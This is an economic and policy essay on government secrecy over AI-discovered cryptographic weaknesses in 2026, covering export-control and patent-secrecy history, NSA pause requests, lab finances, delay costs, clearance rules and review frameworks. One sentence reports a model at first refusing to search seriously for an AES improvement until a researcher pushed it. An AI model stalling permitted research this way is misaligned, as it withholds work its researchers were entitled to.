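In one later case, a company was in a position close to that of a government-backed lab. In 1989 the office equipment company Xerox submitted work by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle for voluntary review. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish, and Xerox agreed because it was a large government contractor and depended on that business. But a reviewer had already passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

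During the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption products, although the mathematics behind them was public. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000, after the *Bernstein* litigation and years of complaints from software companies.

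The controls did have some effect, because American companies often sold foreign customers products with weakened encryption that intelligence agencies could break more easily. But in 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted this encryption, leaving their visitors exposed 15 years after the policy had ended. The controls therefore delayed the adoption of good encryption more than they delayed foreign knowledge of how to build it.

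### What happened to inventions under secrecy orders

Two economic studies measure the effect of secrecy orders across many inventions. Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023) examines the Second World War, when the patent office put more than 11,000 applications under secrecy orders. The orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Gross compared firms' patenting in fields with more and fewer orders, before and after the programme.

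The orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also made it harder to sell the inventions and reduced later work that built on them. Firms that had received orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after most of the orders ended.

Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri studied orders under the 1951 Act in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2024). They matched inventions that had been under secrecy with similar inventions that had not. To compare how much later work followed each, they counted citations in later patents and looked for later patents with similar text. By both measures, far less later work followed the secret inventions, and the gap did not close after the secrecy ended.

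These results support part of the case for secrecy, because hiding the inventions would have affected later work much less if outsiders could easily have made them independently. However, officials choose inventions with military uses, which may lead to fewer later civilian inventions even without secrecy, and matching can correct only for differences that appear in the records.

Patents are also weak evidence of what hostile governments learned. During the war the United States closely guarded the proximity fuze, which used radio waves to detonate a shell near its target, but Julius Rosenberg gave Soviet intelligence a working example in 1944. If a spy obtains an invention that a secrecy order keeps from thousands of law-abiding engineers, the state's own industry loses more than the rival state does.

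### The weaknesses AI labs found in 2026

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two cryptographic results from its Mythos Preview model, described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos found the attack in about 60 hours. The attack halved HAWK's effective key size, so its designers would have to double the keys to restore the original security.

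The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version Mythos attacked scrambles data in 10 rounds, and cryptographers often study weakened variants to judge the safety margin. Mythos made the best known attack on a seven-round variant 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack was still far too demanding for anyone to carry out. Neither result threatened a system in use.

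A rival would need a comparable model and some patience to make similar discoveries, but not a large budget or an unusual team, so such discoveries might not stay secret for long. Each of these two needed about $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices. The person supervising the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in that branch of cryptography. Mythos took a week to find the AES result, and two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct.

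Anthropic told the HAWK team about the attack in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of its work, and then published the full methods. A delay of weeks was enough because nobody had to replace software. In the announcement, Anthropic also asked academics, companies and governments to consider what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate consequences.

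In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, not the code, so a quick software fix would not remove them. They posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

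The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exact dates. They also promised stronger safeguards to prevent their models, including those used only internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Two labs found weaknesses within months of each other, which is the best recent evidence for independent discovery but is not conclusive. It is unclear from the statement whether they found the same weakness, and without dates outsiders cannot calculate how far apart the discoveries were. The two companies also have similar resources, so a foreign lab may take longer to catch up than the second company did.

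### The NSA's pause and its proposed rules

Talks between the administration and the labs began in the summer, and VandeHei reports that the secret held for months. Anthropic had paused its work on AI-powered cryptography by October, according to Reuters' sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google nearly halted its own work in November. The sources said that OpenAI had paused too and that all three companies were acting at the NSA's request. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

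The New York Times also reported that the NSA wanted any remaining research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). That team resembles the separate, cleared team that would be preferable under Holmström and Milgrom's model.

On 2 December the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that websites commonly use. Eight large technology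 companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed a faster move, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto).

The agencies did not name the weakness, but specialists used the NSA's advice about what to replace to infer, within two days, which widely used family of methods was probably affected, as Soghoian (2026) describes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. People who knew the details were, as Soghoian understood it, sworn to secrecy. NIST, the civilian standards body, named no algorithms either. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value, and Soghoian feared that panicked organisations would rush upgrades that could take down important systems.

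Then, on 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA had shared proposals for lasting rules with the companies. Geo News lists three:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Labs would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking.

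Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. Clearances are usual for sensitive government work, but the government has rarely required them for theoretical science. The 2009 classification order does not cover purely private research, so compulsory rules would probably need a contract, a new law or another broad reading of export controls.

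The clearance rule could also deny researchers access to their own discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their work classified and lose the right to read it. Labs would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or restrict important research to Americans.

Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the government's authority on a podcast broadcast the same day. He called encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, and he said that decisions about "who sees what when" rightly belong to the government. His position doesn't amount to approval of every proposed rule, and it differs from OpenAI's objection in June to making government-requested delays the normal way to release a model.

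There is a reasonable argument for his view. A lab may know that a method is weak without knowing which military systems rely on it or whether a foreign agency has already found the weakness. The NSA is more likely to know both. But the NSA also breaks codes, which gives it a reason to keep some weaknesses secret.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award in computer science, makes the opposing case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomes cooperation with security agencies and accepts delays in disclosing dangerous findings, but she objects to slowing the research. Users trust a cryptographic method because many people have tried to break it and failed, so stopping the attempts removes the evidence that it is safe. She also thinks neither national borders nor a few labs can contain a mathematical discovery. Goldwasser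 co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the subject, but no obvious reason to prefer one disclosure rule over another.

In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's argument that adversaries can make similar discoveries even if legitimate research slows. OpenAI accepts that the government may decide, but signals that a long pause would be a bad decision. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Castro (2026) argues more directly in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting the search for vulnerabilities could leave Americans and their government more exposed.

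The government's one good answer to Goldwasser's argument is that secrecy can delay a discovery by others even if it cannot prevent it forever. GCHQ's lead shows that delays of several years have happened. Whether a delay is likely now depends on how quickly a rival can steal or repeat the findings.

### Theft, independent discovery and the gap to China

Intelligence officials worried about Chinese theft. A pause reduces that danger in a way ordinary secrecy cannot, because there is no result to steal, but it also keeps defenders from learning about the weakness. If a Chinese lab finds the weakness first and keeps quiet, the United States may find out only after losing important information.

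A rival that copied enough of the lab's mathematical ability through distillation could also search for the weakness itself, however well the lab guarded its files. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect distillation by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

The American lead over Chinese labs may be short. One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate held for cryptography and Chinese labs continued at full speed, a two-month pause would erase two thirds of the lead.

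This calculation probably overstates the loss. Anthropic paused one line of research but kept improving its models, so it could resume with a stronger system and perhaps repeat two months of work in days. The 90-day figure is also a general estimate, and American labs found the weaknesses with unreleased models, where their lead may be longer than comparisons of public products suggest. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the forbidden research and that there was no way to keep "a monopoly over math". He may well be right about the eventual outcome, but the available evidence does not show when it will happen.

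A simple calculation shows how the two dangers combine. Suppose a rival would take 12 months on average to find a weakness independently and 24 months on average to steal it. If either event is equally likely to happen at any time, and neither affects the other, the average time before the rival has it is

1 / (1/12 + 1/24) = 8 months.

The chance that the secret lasts *t* months is e^(−*t*/8), which is 69% for three months and 5% for two years. Perfect security against theft would raise the two-year figure only to 14%, because the rival could still find the weakness independently. The inputs are invented, but in general, when independent discovery is fast, better security can add only a little to the chance of keeping a secret for long.

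Announcements may speed up independent discovery. In Anthropic's work on AES, the model at first refused to look seriously for an improvement because it had concluded that none was possible, and a researcher had to push it to continue. A foreign lab that reads an official warning knows that its search is worthwhile. If that knowledge halved the average time to rediscovery in the example to six months, the chance of keeping the secret for three months would fall from 69% to 54%.

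### Time for repairs or a lasting monopoly

A state may keep a weakness in encryption secret until defenders have fixed it, which works if they finish before an enemy finds it. A state may also keep the weakness secret so that it can continue to exploit it. This works only if the enemy keeps using the weak encryption, so the state usually has to leave its own citizens and companies uninformed too.

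The delay needed to repair an ordinary software flaw can be short. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives developers 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Replacing the mathematics behind internet security takes longer because each organisation has to find every place where it uses the old method. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving to post-quantum encryption, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Smaller organisations will probably need more time.

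The December warning handled this problem sensibly by describing the remedy but not the attack. A hospital can replace its encryption without learning how to break it, so the labs can keep their methods private during the repairs. However, the warning also shows foreign researchers roughly where to look. Because the migration takes many months, officials cannot count on secrecy lasting until everyone has finished, so an early warning is more useful than a long silence.

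The case for a monopoly is much weaker under the same conditions. An intelligence agency benefits from a hidden weakness in an encryption method as long as its targets keep using that method, but anyone who finds the weakness independently can use it against the agency's own country. This risk grows with the number of capable labs. Agencies may still want a monopoly because they may have stored years of encrypted messages, which senders cannot protect by upgrading later. That gives agencies a reason to keep the discovery secret even after public warnings have made it less useful against new messages.

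Nobody outside the classified system knows whether the NSA had found the weaknesses before the labs did. Soghoian raises the possibility but doesn't claim to have evidence. If the agency had, an earlier warning could have spared companies much of the rushed migration. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal flaws it discovers, but Soghoian considers the process biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics itself.

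The proposed first look could be used for either repairs or codebreaking. It would help with repairs if the NSA had to advise defenders by a fixed date and people outside the intelligence agencies could review any extension. Without such a deadline, the NSA could use each finding to break codes, and the lab that reported it might have no way to tell whether it had done so.

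## What a lab loses when it cannot sell or publish its best work

When a state gains months or years from secrecy, the lab loses sales and may also lose researchers. A rich lab with loyal customers can wait much longer to release its work than one that needs next quarter's revenue to pay for its computers.

### The finances of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue was almost $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to the company's amended prospectus, cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2.0 billion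 non-cash charge for matching donations.

OpenAI has less revenue and loses far more. It told investors that its revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its operating loss at $13.5 billion. OpenAI prefers an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

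| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Money available | $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line | $130 billion, according to a source |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at its listing | $1.25 trillion sought in November, since reduced |
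| Stock market listing | November 2026 | Planned for 2027 |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable. According to 赵 in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, Anthropic counts everything that customers spend on its models through cloud partners and treats the partners' share as a cost, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

Both companies have planned for sales to keep growing. Anthropic's amended filing raised its purchase commitments and leases to about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo says the payments run over the next two decades, so they would average about $45 billion a year. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 alone.

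At their third-quarter pace, the two labs together sell about $108 billion a year. US intelligence agencies received about $106 billion in 2024, and Chessen and Martell's modern Apollo programme would cost roughly $100 billion a year. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research outside medicine, received about $9 billion in 2024, a little over half of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. An intelligence agency could afford to be a large customer of either lab, but it would need several times its current budget to replace all the lab's other customers.

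### A six-month delay, with and without competitors

Suppose a lab is earning revenue at a rate of $50 billion a year, roughly the same as OpenAI. A new model would raise that by 20%, or $10 billion a year, but the government asks the lab to delay its release by six months.

If every lab has to wait, including foreign ones, customers have no better product to switch to. The lab keeps its $50 billion in annual revenue but loses $5 billion, which is half a year of the extra $10 billion the launch would have added. After the launch, its annual revenue rises to $60 billion, six months late.

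Now suppose that only this lab has to wait, and customers who account for 10% of its revenue leave for a rival on the first day. The lab still misses out on the $5 billion, and it also loses half a year of revenue from the departing customers, another $2.5 billion. When it launches, a 20% rise on its remaining $45 billion of annual revenue brings the total to $54 billion instead of $60 billion. If the lost customers return at a steady rate over the following two years, that $6 billion annual gap shrinks to nothing and costs the lab a further $6 billion in total.

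| Source of loss | Every lab waits | Only this lab waits |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales missed before launch | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Departed customers' spending before launch | None | $2.5 billion |
| Departed customers' spending after launch | None | $6 billion |
| Total | $5 billion | $13.5 billion |

With *R* for annual revenue, *g* for the rise the model would bring, *T* for the delay in years, *a* for the share of customers who leave and *L* for the average time they stay away after the launch, the second loss is

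*R* × *g* × *T* + *R* × *a* × *T* + *R* × (1 + *g*) × *a* × *L*.

The first term is the whole loss when every lab waits, and it stops growing on the day the government lifts the restriction. The last term does not depend on the length of the delay. A customer that has rewritten its software for a competitor's model and signed a contract will not come back just because the restriction has ended. If the customers in the example never returned, the lab would lose $6 billion a year indefinitely.

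*L* is the least certain number. Many businesses spread their work across several labs so that they can change suppliers quickly, which makes them more likely to leave during a delay but also easier to win back. If all the businesses that left returned at a steady rate within six months of the launch, the total would fall to $9 billion.

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), so losing two average customers from that group might cut revenue by about 10%. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing models. Losing a customer may also mean losing a lot of future growth, since Rijo reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much in September 2026 as a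 year earlier.

All these figures are for lost revenue. A lab that rents computers by the month can return some when customers leave, so its profit falls by less than its revenue. A lab that has committed to years of payments must keep paying for the machines or find another use for them.

A government that restrains all its own labs equally still imposes the larger loss on the domestic industry as a whole if Chinese companies keep launching models that customers consider good enough.

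### What the June shutdown cost

Anthropic's investors were already concerned about government interference before the Commerce Department's order of 12 June. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published ten days earlier, mentioned a possible rule requiring companies to share new models with regulators before release. It did not mention that officials might cut off users' access to a model already on sale.

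After the order, analysts focused on the risk that customers could lose access to a model. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank gave the customer's view in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*: "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, expected users of OpenAI's and Google's models to worry too. He thought their worry would help models with published weights, many of them Chinese, because no government can cut off a copy that customers run on their own computers.

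In an interview for *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), the cloud analyst David Linthicum predicted a "chilling effect" on research and said other labs might hesitate to launch. He also expected Anthropic and the government to reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. They took 18 days to reconcile, and the Commerce Department has not publicly repeated the order.

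The direct loss was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and subscribers were due to get it at no extra charge for the first two weeks. If it would have immediately raised Anthropic's average daily revenue that quarter by 20%, losing it for 18 days cost about $460 million, or 4% of the quarter's sales. Axios pointed out that labs usually subsidise their most powerful models at first, so the shutdown also saved Anthropic some money.

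No published figure appears to isolate the customers or sales that Anthropic lost afterwards. The company's draft prospectus gave the June restrictions as an example of government action that could damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus's warning of "material revenue losses" concerned the earlier dispute with the Pentagon, during which the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In one measured loss from that dispute, the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June, Roytburg reports.

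Anthropic's growth slowed after the shutdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, which included the whole outage, and 47% in the third. Blodget (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that monthly sales barely grew between July and September.

The timing makes the shutdown an unlikely main cause. By the end of July, a month after the order ended, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, well above its second-quarter average of about $46 billion a year. Customers frightened by the order should have started leaving by then, although some may have had to wait for contracts to expire.

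There are other explanations. Spending by the heaviest AI users peaked in July, according to data from the payments company Ramp on more than 85,000 US businesses, cited in SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Mowshowitz blames customers' dislike of several Anthropic models, problems with data retention in Fable, and a strong competing model from OpenAI. OpenAI gained momentum during the quarter, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes to new models and aggressive price cuts. Some of its new business may have come from customers who no longer trusted Anthropic's supply, but lower prices would have attracted them anyway.

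Investors did not stay away for long. In June, Roytburg described Anthropic as valued at nearly $1 trillion. In November it sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (The New Indian Express, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The shares opened 34% higher (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The price might have been higher without the risk of another order, but buyers evidently did not expect long or frequent interruptions. They had seen one that lasted 18 days, but that gave them little basis for predicting what would happen if a government wanted to keep a model secret for two years.

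### Selling the older model and keeping the best one inside

A lab under pressure to withhold a model can keep selling its previous one, as Anthropic did in June. But the older model brings in less revenue over time because competitors keep improving theirs and cutting prices.

OpenAI's recent results give a rough idea of how quickly a lab suffers when customers don't want its newest model. Early users responded poorly to GPT-6.2, and the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Forlini reports that this was about 20% below internal expectations, which implies a target of about $62.5 billion and a shortfall of $12.5 billion a year. That is close to the $10 billion a year that the lab in the example misses out on during its delay. But OpenAI may have set an unrealistic target, and its figures come from anonymous sources.

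The lab could also use the withheld model internally. CNAS counts this as an indirect way to earn money, and for an AI lab the most valuable use may be research on the next model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI speed up AI research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In the amended filing, Anthropic added that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

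Wanting to use a model for research is a weaker reason to withhold it than it first appears, because a lab can sell the model and still use it for research. Withholding helps research only if customers would interfere with it. They might use computing power that researchers need, or competitors among them might copy the model through distillation. Computing power was clearly scarce at Anthropic in the third quarter, when the company paid high prices to rent more at short notice.

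In the delay example, the lab would have revenue of $60 billion after its launch. Suppose the next model would add 20%, or $12 billion a year, so that each month sooner the lab releases it is worth $1 billion. If six months of computing power freed from serving customers let the lab finish that model six months sooner, it would gain $6 billion. That is more than the $5 billion it loses when every lab waits, so it might agree to wait even without payment. But it is less than half of the $13.5 billion the lab loses when it waits alone.

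A lab that believes its research is about to accelerate sharply will put more value on a head start. It may accept a few billion dollars of missed sales if starting early lets it stay ahead for years. Officials would also most want secrecy at that point, so the lab and the state could agree to keep the model off the market, though they might still disagree about who sees it. CNAS warns that internal use is hard for outsiders to monitor and recommends requiring companies to tell the government about severe risks from it.

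A lab still has to pay its computer suppliers, however, and faster research brings in no money for that until it produces something to sell. If OpenAI could spend the whole $130 billion that Forlini's source mentions, the money would last nearly three years at the current rate of cash burn. If OpenAI also lost its $50 billion of annual revenue and cut no costs, the money would last about 16 months. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, so its $146.6 billion would cover about two years at that rate without any sales. It has since raised more by listing its shares, but it also faces larger computing bills.

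These calculations suggest that either company could afford to hold back one model for six months while selling its older ones. Neither could stop selling altogether for long, and trouble would start well before the money ran out. Forlini reports that OpenAI is already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, possibly because its growth has slowed. Investors tend to become reluctant when a lab has lost sales and most needs their money. A smaller lab without such reserves might have to launch its best model within weeks, even if it would much rather keep it for research.

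### The price of publishing

Many scientists will accept lower pay to be able to publish. The economist Scott Stern measured this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He asked biologists finishing postdoctoral posts about all their job offers, including the salary and whether the employer would let them publish.

Stern compared different job offers to the same scientist, because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would skew a simple comparison of salaries. Companies that allowed publication offered roughly 25% less than those that did not. An employer that stops its scientists from publishing might therefore have to raise salaries by about a third, for example from 75 to 100.

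The sample was small, and biologists in the 1990s may have had different priorities from AI researchers today. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach later surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering for *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014) and found that the price the students put on publishing varied widely.

Even if Stern's estimate held for an AI lab, the cost of higher pay would be manageable. Raising the pay of 1,000 researchers by a third, from an assumed average of $1 million, would cost about $330 million a year, far less than the $5 billion that the lab in the example loses from the shorter list of harms. Researchers at labs with closed models have also already given up much of their freedom to publish, because their employers keep training methods as trade secrets. State secrecy further limits what they can publish, and it applies to the most important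 results. For example, the people who found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December cannot yet describe how they found them.

Higher pay may not keep someone who objects to the secrecy. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, and many had joined because of its safety mission. The company warned in its prospectus that some might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values. A researcher might accept secrecy while hospitals repair their software, but resign if the secrecy were meant to help an agency break into foreign networks.

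### Researchers who cannot get clearance

Clearance and nationality rules could force out people who want to stay. The US government generally grants security clearances only to citizens, and gives a foreigner limited access only when an agency needs that person's special expertise. Checks for the highest clearances often take many months, and even a citizen may be unable to do the work until they are finished.

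Foreign birth is an imperfect measure of who would be excluded, because many immigrants become citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China are now Americans, but investigators may still take longer to clear people with family abroad.

Suppose 600 of a lab's 1,000 researchers were born abroad, and half of those have become citizens. A clearance rule that required citizenship would exclude the other 300. If the rule applied only to a team of 50 working on cryptography, the lab could probably staff the team from the remaining 700, although it might lose its best specialist. If the rule covered the lab's strongest model, those 300 would lose a tool that their colleagues used every day.

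The second kind of rule does more harm as AI does more of the research. Anthropic's foreign employees temporarily lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but they could still use older models. At a lab where the newest model does much of the programming and runs many of the experiments, an employee who is barred from using it will struggle to contribute at all.

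## Whether exclusivity clauses can settle who gets a capability and when

If a lab and a government expect to argue over every launch, they can try to agree in advance on who gets a new capability and when. Contracts can do this in four ways, and a lab that confuses them could give up much more than it intended.

| Term | What the state gets | What the lab can still sell |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | A capability that no other customer has, for a set period | Everything except that capability |
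| First-look right | A view of a model or finding before anyone else outside the lab | Everything, once the officials have looked |
| Timed delay | A period in which nobody can buy the capability, perhaps including the state | Older models until the date, then everything |
| Limit on uses or customers | Some assurance that certain people cannot buy it, or cannot use it for certain tasks | The model, to everyone else |

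An agency needs exclusive use of a capability to break into foreign networks, but only a first look to warn hospitals. Officials can also combine terms, as they did with GPT-5.6, which a few approved companies received while the public waited. The NSA's proposed first look at code-breaking discoveries would be a small burden on a lab by itself, but the agency could then ask the lab to keep each discovery secret.

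### The first look in the June order

President Trump set out general terms of this kind on 2 June 2026 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A developer can ask officials whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides by comparing the model's hacking abilities with a threshold derived from classified tests. Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Developers and the government choose those partners together.

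The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although press reports often say they end at the public launch. The White House set no limit on how long the partners can have exclusive access, so the public could wait for months without anyone violating the order.

The cost of the window depends on when it starts. In the earlier example of a lab whose new model would add $10 billion a year in sales, a 30-day delay would cost about $820 million. If officials examine the model while the lab is still finishing its own tests, the window need not delay the launch.

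The White House also specified that these provisions do not authorise compulsory licences or permits. That assurance covers only the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves every other power that agencies have by law. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Secretary used one of those powers against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a lab whose review lasted 60 days could not sue under it.

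Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, notes that officials had earlier considered a 90-day window and that taking part may be nearly compulsory in practice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, goes further in 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, calling the arrangement a system of soft compliance in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Developers that saw Anthropic lose two products in June would probably agree.

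Officials finished the detailed framework by the deadline of 1 August. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August they went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with that meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports these terms:

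- The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but officials had clearly defined neither phrase.
- Companies should submit models that are as close as possible to launch.
- A group of officials, not a single agency, carries out the review.
- The models stay in high-security environments, and the lab's own employees have limited access to them.

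The second and fourth terms increase the lab's losses from the window. Once a model is ready to launch, no testing remains to be done during the review. Limits on the lab's own staff also remove much of the benefit of using a withheld model for research.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirms that the framework leaves out models with published weights. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, but a voluntary American review would not have reached Chinese developers. Some makers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed products that appear to have government approval.

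More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that they argued secrecy favours the largest labs, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

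Hiding the test problems makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the length of the review, how officials choose partners or the procedure for resolving disagreements. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise developers to consider a possible 30-day access period when planning launches. A small lab that has never seen the framework cannot tell whether it needs to allow for that period.

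### Buying, ordering and requesting control of satellite images

Since the 1990s, governments have been trying to control what private satellite companies sell. The US government licenses American operators, and the licences for more advanced satellites let the Commerce Secretary restrict what operators photograph or distribute when national security requires it. People in the industry call this power shutter control. As far as the public record shows, no administration has formally used it.

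In October 2001, when the United States began bombing Afghanistan, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of Afghanistan and nearby areas, though it could have tried to restrict them by order. Ikonos, which belonged to the company Space Imaging, was then the only commercial satellite selling images sharp enough to show objects about a metre across. The agency paid about $1.9 million for 30 days and renewed the deal once. KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site, cites the purchase as a way to withhold images without invoking shutter control, the government's legal power to restrict commercial satellite imaging. The purchase also spared officials a lawsuit from news organisations, which had long argued that shutter control would violate the First Amendment.

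The agency let the contract lapse in early December. By then the Taliban had lost Kabul and most of the country, so the images were presumably less sensitive.

The US government tried a request instead in 2026, during the war with Iran. The Californian company Planet Labs had already imposed a 14-day delay on its Middle East images in March. On 4 April it extended this to an indefinite hold on images taken since 9 March, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). In an email to customers quoted by Free Press Journal, the company said the government had asked all providers to act "voluntarily" and that it expected the policy to last until the conflict ended. The email is good evidence that the request was real, although the Pentagon declined to answer questions about it. Vantor, another American provider, had imposed its own restrictions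 earlier, which it attributed to company policy.

| | Purchase in 2001 | Shutter control | Request in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company complies | It signed a contract | Its licence requires it | Its largest customer asked |
| Images affected | Ikonos images of Afghanistan and nearby areas | Any that officials specify | Iran and much of the Middle East, from all providers |
| Duration | About two months | Until officials lift it | Indefinite, with partial restoration by Planet |

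Кенер (2026) reports in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* that Planet restored access to about 250,000 images in early July. But access was still only partly restored in late November, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a New York Times opinion piece. By then the restrictions had expanded to include Gaza and southern Lebanon.

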